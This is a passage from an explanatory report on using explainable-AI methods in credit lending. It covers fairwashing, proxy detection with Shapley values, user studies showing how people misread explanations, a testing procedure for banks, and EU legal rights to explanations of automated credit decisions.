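| Surrogate | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

The surrogate agrees with the model on 90% of cases in each group, so comparing agreement rates would show no difference between the groups. It still hides four-fifths of the gap in approval rates, because its errors lower group A's rate and raise group B's. A bank therefore has to check the direction of the errors as well as how often they occur.

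*Fairwashing* means using explanations to create a false impression that a model is fair. It can be deliberate. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers can build discriminatory models whose bias LIME and SHAP do not reveal. An auditor should therefore examine a lender's actual decisions by group rather than accept its explanations as proof of fairness.

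Accurate explanations can also make decisions less fair. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues asked 350 people to predict whether borrowers would repay on time, with advice from a deliberately biased model. The loan records were real, but the researchers had added artificial genders and universities. Some participants saw the borrower's gender, while others saw the university, which was a proxy for gender because some universities were women's colleges. In each set of ten borrowers, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

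Explanations helped participants notice the unfairness when gender was visible, but made no significant difference to how fair they thought the model was when they saw only the university. In both cases, participants who saw explanations predicted on-time repayment for fewer women than participants who did not. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the model's predictions.

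Participants' accuracy also rose, but the researchers had assigned genders so that women were more likely to have repaid late. Agreeing with the biased model therefore improved a participant's score. A real lender whose records reflect past discrimination could face the same problem if it judged explanations only by whether they made loan officers more accurate.

### Using explanations to find proxies

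The case for explanations is much stronger when the reader also has data on groups. One method compares each feature's average Shapley value in the two groups. In the opening example, suppose the groups are the same size, so the average approval rate is 57.5%. Living in the first area then adds 22.5 percentage points, and living in the second subtracts 27.5.

- group A's average: 0.8 × 22.5 − 0.2 × 27.5 = +12.5
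- group B's average: 0.3 × 22.5 − 0.7 × 27.5 = −12.5

The difference is 25 points, the whole gap in approval rates. Counting approvals by group shows the gap, and the Shapley values attribute it to area. In a model with many features, this would give developers a short list to investigate.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a more general test, the Equal Treatment Inspector. It trains a second model to predict people's group from the Shapley values of the original model's decisions about them. If the second model does better than chance, the features' contributions to those decisions differ between the groups. In the example, the second model could predict A whenever area raised the score and B whenever area lowered it. It would be right for 80% of group A and 70% of group B, or 75% overall, compared with 50% by chance.

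This test can find problems that approval rates miss. For example, a model might favour group B on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out and approval rates are equal. The inspector could still tell the groups apart. Being able to tell them apart does not prove that the model is unfair, however, because legitimate features such as income can also differ between groups.

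Ferrara's thesis also includes a test that removes the influence of the permitted features, then checks for any remaining link between group and outcome. If area counted as permitted, a test of this kind would find no such link for the same lender, because both groups have the same approval rate within each area. The inspector would still flag the lender. People have to judge whether area should be permitted, because no calculation can settle it.

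Goyal and colleagues found that people can also make better use of explanations when they know about the proxy. They told some participants that the model was biased and showed them which universities were associated with women. Without explanations, this made participants more aware of the unfairness but did not make their decisions significantly fairer. When participants also saw explanations, their decisions became fairer too. The participants were online workers, not loan officers, so a bank would need to repeat the test with its own staff.

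After removing a proxy, the developer has to retrain the model and measure accuracy and the gap again, because other features may carry the same information. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues judge explanation tools partly by whether they help lenders manage their obligation to look for less discriminatory alternatives, a more demanding standard than whether the tools can identify a suspicious feature.

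These methods require data on which group each person belongs to, and Datta and colleagues point out that US credit rules restrict lenders' collection of demographic data. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also has provisions on self-testing and on collecting information for monitoring, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Some lenders estimate group membership statistically instead, but errors in the estimates could hide or exaggerate a gap between groups. During the 2026 rule change, a few commenters asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders could lawfully use such estimates to check their own compliance.

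The four-fifths rule also does not account for group size, so a small group can fail it by chance. Suppose a lender approves 70% of its applicants overall and 11 of the 20 from a small group. The group's 55% rate fails the rule, but if every applicant had a 70% chance of approval, the lender would still approve 11 or fewer out of 20 about 11% of the time. In a group of 2,000, a 60% rate would pass the rule, although chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the difference. Ferrara recommends using statistical tests suited to the size of the group and accepting that some groups are too small for a conclusion.

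### Harms outside the model

Some ethical problems, such as lack of consent, would remain even if approval rates were equal and every explanation were faithful. ProtoDash justifies a decision by showing a loan officer the records of past applicants, who gave their details to get a loan and may not have expected this use. Datta and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of US adults were uncomfortable with companies sharing their personal data with outside researchers, even to improve society. Explanations can also help an outsider work out whether a person's record was in the training data. The Earnest settlement bars the company from asking applicants for access to their social media accounts, even if a model would give the information little weight.

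A feature score also does not show whether a model is suitable for its purpose. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate earlier refinancing decisions, which the state considered arbitrary and unfair. A faithful explanation of the newer model could list the features it used without revealing whether it was copying those decisions. A reviewer would need records of how the developers chose the training data and the outcome to predict.

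*Contestability* means people can challenge a decision and have someone review it. Pi writes that this requires an explanation, but that an explanation does not settle who is accountable or how the review should work. Critics object that an appeal puts the burden on the person affected. In the opening example, a refused applicant could learn that their area counted against them, but could not see from one decision that group B had a much lower approval rate. Only the lender or an outside body with access to many decisions could discover that difference.

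### Pairing explanations with group tests

Alikhademi and colleagues suggest using AI Explainability 360 together with AI Fairness 360, a separate IBM toolkit for detecting and reducing bias. Balagopalan and colleagues used AI Fairness 360 to train a network while a second model tried to guess people's group from its predictions, and the network learned to make guessing harder. On the bar-exam data, the gap in predicted pass rates fell from 14 to 9 points, and the difference in a tree surrogate's faithfulness between racial groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points.

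With the gap in pass rates between groups reduced to about 1 point, the network predicted that over 99% of students would pass. These predictions were almost useless, even though the groups were nearly equal. A developer therefore needs to report accuracy and the range of predictions alongside any fairness score.

The checklist below applies the same approach to a lender. The tests in the last row should cover the whole lending process, including automatic rejections and changes made by staff. The Earnest settlement requires such tests every year and suggests repeating them after events such as a model update or a credible employee complaint.

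| Stage | Check with explanations | Test by group | Questions for people to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Do summaries and typical cases reveal coding errors or missing people? | How many applicants are there, how many repaid, and how well do the features predict group? | Did applicants agree to this use of their data? |
| Designing the model | Which features do the rules or curves use, and can the lender justify each one? | How do approval and error rates compare with those of equally accurate alternatives? | Is this the right outcome to predict? |
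| After training | Which features account for the gap in approvals? | Are explanations equally faithful, and do their errors favour one group? | Which differences between groups are acceptable? |
| In use | Do the reasons sent to applicants match the actual decisions? | What are the approval rates and loan terms across the whole process? | Who reviews an appeal, and can they change the decision? |

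## Testing whether the intended users understand the explanation

A bank can send a refused applicant a faithful explanation and still leave them with a false belief about the decision. This happens when the applicant doesn't know something the developer took for granted, such as what a feature score is measured against. Measuring how often this happens requires testing explanations with people.

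### Misreading a credit explanation

A bar chart of feature scores shows what a model's output depends on, but users can easily misread it as a list of causes. Suppose the longest bar on an applicant's chart is for recent credit inquiries. This doesn't mean that inquiries make people default. People who are short of money may apply for more credit, and one of them who stopped applying could improve their score without becoming any more able to repay. *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2023) lists the inability to infer causality among the limitations of both SHAP and LIME.

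Readers can also overlook the baseline. In the model that adds two points of risk for every recent inquiry, an applicant with two inquiries gets a Shapley value of −2, because the average applicant has three. The negative value means only that this applicant had fewer inquiries than average, but the applicant could conclude that inquiries lower their risk and that they should make more.

Users can easily mistake a counterfactual for a promise. The three changes for applicant 1272 describe how the network would have rated a different version of one past application, but the applicant may think the bank will lend to anyone who makes them. By the time the applicant has made these changes, other entries in their credit report will have changed, the bank may have retrained its model, and a lending rule outside the model may still block the loan.

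A bank could add a sentence to its letter to prevent each mistake. It would still need to check that the sentence works, because even professionals who can consult a tutorial misread explanations.

### Data scientists and their own tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use either InterpretML's additive models or SHAP. Each participant had a printed tutorial, a trained model, and census data that the researchers had altered to include common faults. For example, they changed the age to 38, the average, for 10% of the people who earned over $50,000, which made the model's predictions spike at that age.

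Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike, although the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. One participant who noticed the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three names. On average, participants identified two or three of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

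The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw real explanations, and the rest saw explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The rearranged versions lowered people's confidence in the model but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for use. Overall, about two-thirds of respondents rated its readiness highly.

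Kaur and colleagues asked participants what the score axis meant on a plot of a single prediction. Only 5.6% described it accurately, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Many in the second group thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true outcomes. A bank has little reason to expect applicants to understand the same charts any better.

InterpretML's users read the plots more accurately than SHAP's users and found the work less demanding. This is evidence in favour of directly interpretable models, but some of the researchers had developed InterpretML, and the two groups saw different models. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either tool was better than no explanation.

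### Clear models and unusual cases

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 online participants, over four experiments, to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

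Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely to follow the model. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's estimates. Still, those who had any version of the model did better on these apartments than those who had none.

The model's formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula corrected this estimate less than people who saw only the prediction. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula also made larger errors, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

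| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the three-bathroom estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, no significant difference with it |

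Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the apartment. Their fourth experiment supports this, because warning participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the measurable harm. The participants were lay people, however, and experienced estate agents might have noticed the three bathrooms without a warning.

A loan officer could make a similar mistake with the two-clause rule set. Suppose the bank forgot to mark the special codes as missing values, and an applicant's risk score appears as −9. The officer could correctly confirm that −9 is below 72, so the rating should be Bad, without realising that −9 is a special code. A warning about values outside the normal range would help more than a clearer rule. The FICO challenge could not have revealed this problem because it scored how well people predicted a model's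 output, not whether they caught its errors.

### What happens across many studies

Few researchers test explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainability in a large database and identified only 128 (0.7%) that did so. The real share is probably higher, because their search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" in titles and abstracts and would miss studies described only in the body of a paper. An earlier survey they cite found tests with users in one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences.

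The 128 studies also varied in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on only two or three experts. Many measured little more than whether participants thought the method was explainable.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 27 articles on classification tasks, such as rating an applicant Good or Bad. People given AI advice with explanations performed better than people given no help, in comparisons covering 4,589 participants, but only slightly better than people given AI advice alone, in comparisons covering 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature scores, counterfactuals or examples) made no significant difference.

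Paterakis and colleagues also summarise user studies in which explaining single predictions helped users no more than showing the model's confidence. That probability is very easy to display, so an explanation should have to help users more than that.

Explanations may work better when people can find out whether the model was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI, comparing each human-AI combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse when people got explanations but no feedback on outcomes, and 0.30 better when they got both.

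The second figure is uncertain. It comes from only 24 of the 370 results, and its plausible range is −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could be responsible.

The idea is still worth trying in lending, where officers may wait two years to learn whether a borrower fell behind on payments. They could practise on old applications, reading the model's explanation before each decision and seeing the real outcome straight afterwards. This would also teach them which kinds of applicant the model tends to get wrong.

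### Fixed personas or a conversation

A *persona* is a type of person who receives an explanation, such as the loan officer, applicant and executive in IBM's examples. Designing for personas prevents obvious mismatches, like sending an applicant a surrogate model. But people with the same job can want very different things from an explanation.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on Titanic passenger records. Novices built stories around the plots and tended to treat them as the truth. One concluded from a plot that men had been more likely to survive than women, the reverse of what happened. Experts were more sceptical, but several blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model. Novices preferred simple bar charts, while experts preferred denser displays such as tables of counterfactuals.

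The novices averaged 81% on ten questions about the model, and the experts averaged 74%. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the difference to the novices studying the plots more closely, but with 23 people it could easily be chance. Either way, seniority would be a poor guide to who needs help reading an explanation.

Another approach is to let readers choose what they see. *Interpreting Interpretability* recommends tools that can answer follow-up questions, and *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports some demand for this kind of choice. Ten machine-learning practitioners tried a tool that presented its explanations in several ways. Most used it successfully, although they struggled with background concepts such as how common each outcome is before taking the features into account. The researchers wanted to know which presentation people preferred, but participants often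 used all of them and asked to be able to switch.

Language models let users hold a full conversation about an explanation. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 42 people who had to predict hourly bicycle rentals. The study compared a chat assistant that could query the model with a fixed page of questions and answers. Everyone saw the predictions and curves of an explainable boosting machine, which the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data so that it made errors, such as predicting more rentals in high winds.

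Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback, then made new predictions without assistance. Their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. They correctly answered 48% of the questions about how the model worked and identified 33% of its weak spots, when guessing would give 20% and 17% respectively. The researchers found no difference between the chat assistant and the fixed page, and participants made only modest use of either.

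The result is encouraging about people's ability to correct a bad model, but it doesn't show that the explanations were responsible. Every participant had the curves, and anyone who has cycled in a strong wind could guess that the model was wrong about wind. Few applicants or loan officers have intuitions as reliable about credit risk. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from conversation, and Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger trial.

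*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) warns that a fluent but incorrect rationale from a language model can hide an error. Its three experiments, which used visual puzzles and questions from the US law school admission test, suggest that the best form of support depends on the task. A bank therefore can't assume a chat assistant that helps its data scientists will also help its customers.

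A sensible compromise is to choose the first explanation by persona and provide more on request, so that every refused applicant gets wording the bank has tested. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them. If the bank adds a chat assistant, the assistant should take its figures from the credit model. Staff cannot check every conversation, but they should check the assistant's answers to common questions against the model's output.

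### A test procedure for the bank

The test should measure what people can do with an explanation:

1. Write down the reader's task. An applicant needs to understand the refusal, notice a wrong entry in their record and decide whether to appeal. A loan officer needs to know when to overrule the model.
2. Recruit people like the intended readers, and make sure they do their own work. Naqvi and colleagues had to discard their first round of recruitment because most of the people they interviewed knew less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the sessions.
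3. Pick old applications with known outcomes. Include some that the model got wrong and some with unusual records.
4. Assign people at random to see the decision alone, the decision with the model's probability, or the decision with the planned explanation. Another group can see a scrambled explanation. If it works as well as the real one, people are not using the content.
5. Ask participants to predict the model's rating for new applicants, and for familiar applicants with one value changed.
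6. Ask them to judge applicants themselves. Count separately how often they accept a correct rating and how often they reject a wrong one.
7. Include a question about each likely misreading, such as "If this applicant makes all three changes, is the bank certain to approve the loan?"
8. Leave questions about satisfaction, trust and confidence until the end, and report the answers separately.

Separate counts matter in the sixth step because overall accuracy can hide a serious problem. In this made-up example, the model is right about 80% of applicants:

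| | Decision alone | Decision with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officers accept a correct rating | 85% | 95% |
| Officers reject a wrong rating | 50% | 10% |
| Officers' overall accuracy | 78% | 78% |

The explanation appears to make no difference to accuracy, but it has almost stopped officers from catching errors. If the bank gave this explanation to its staff, their review would protect applicants very little.

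The number of participants needed depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose 60% of applicants answer a question correctly without the explanation, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. At the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 150 people in each group. A test with 20 people per group would probably miss an improvement of that size.

Satisfaction scores are much easier to collect, which is one reason to be wary of them. *MetaExplainer* (2025) describes a system that produces several types of explanation, and reports that over 90% of its 20 study participants responded positively on trust and curiosity. The scoring appears to count neutral answers as positive, and some participants still hesitated to use the system for decisions. Even if 90% did respond positively, that would show that they liked the explanations, not that they understood them.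 The data scientists who rated their own understanding at 5.6 out of 7 had missed most of the faults present.

Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because an applicant who finds a letter insulting or exhausting may not read to the end. But the bank should not choose a better-liked letter over one that more people understand.

### The applicant's legal rights

EU law also requires explanations to be understandable. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025).

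The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The business has to describe the procedure and principles it used, so that the person can tell which of their data went into the decision and how. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025* notes that the business does not have to hand over the algorithm.

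A business can't withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings*, 2025).

The court also indicated that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so a bank that uses this approach should test whether applicants read the explanation as a promise of approval. The court did not require user tests, but their results would help show that a letter meets its standard.

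These duties can apply to a credit-scoring company as well as a lender. In an earlier case about the German company SCHUFA, the court treated a credit score as an automated decision if another business "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Having a loan officer approve each refusal would not necessarily avoid these duties if the officer nearly always follows the score.

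Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the AI system. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* summarises it as a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, confirms that assessing people's creditworthiness is normally a high-risk use. Unlike the data-protection rules on automated decisions, Article 86 can also apply when a person makes the final decision using the system's output.

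Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, so applicants can already use it. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main obligations for high-risk uses such as credit assessment from that date to 2 December 2027. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the postponed requirements are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the remaining provisions apply from 2 August 2026 unless the amendment postponed them.

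A bank that waits until December 2027 to provide explanations is taking a legal risk. A lender could argue that the right to an explanation has no practical effect until then, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, but no court or regulator has settled the point. If the bank's refusals are automated, it already owes an explanation under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.
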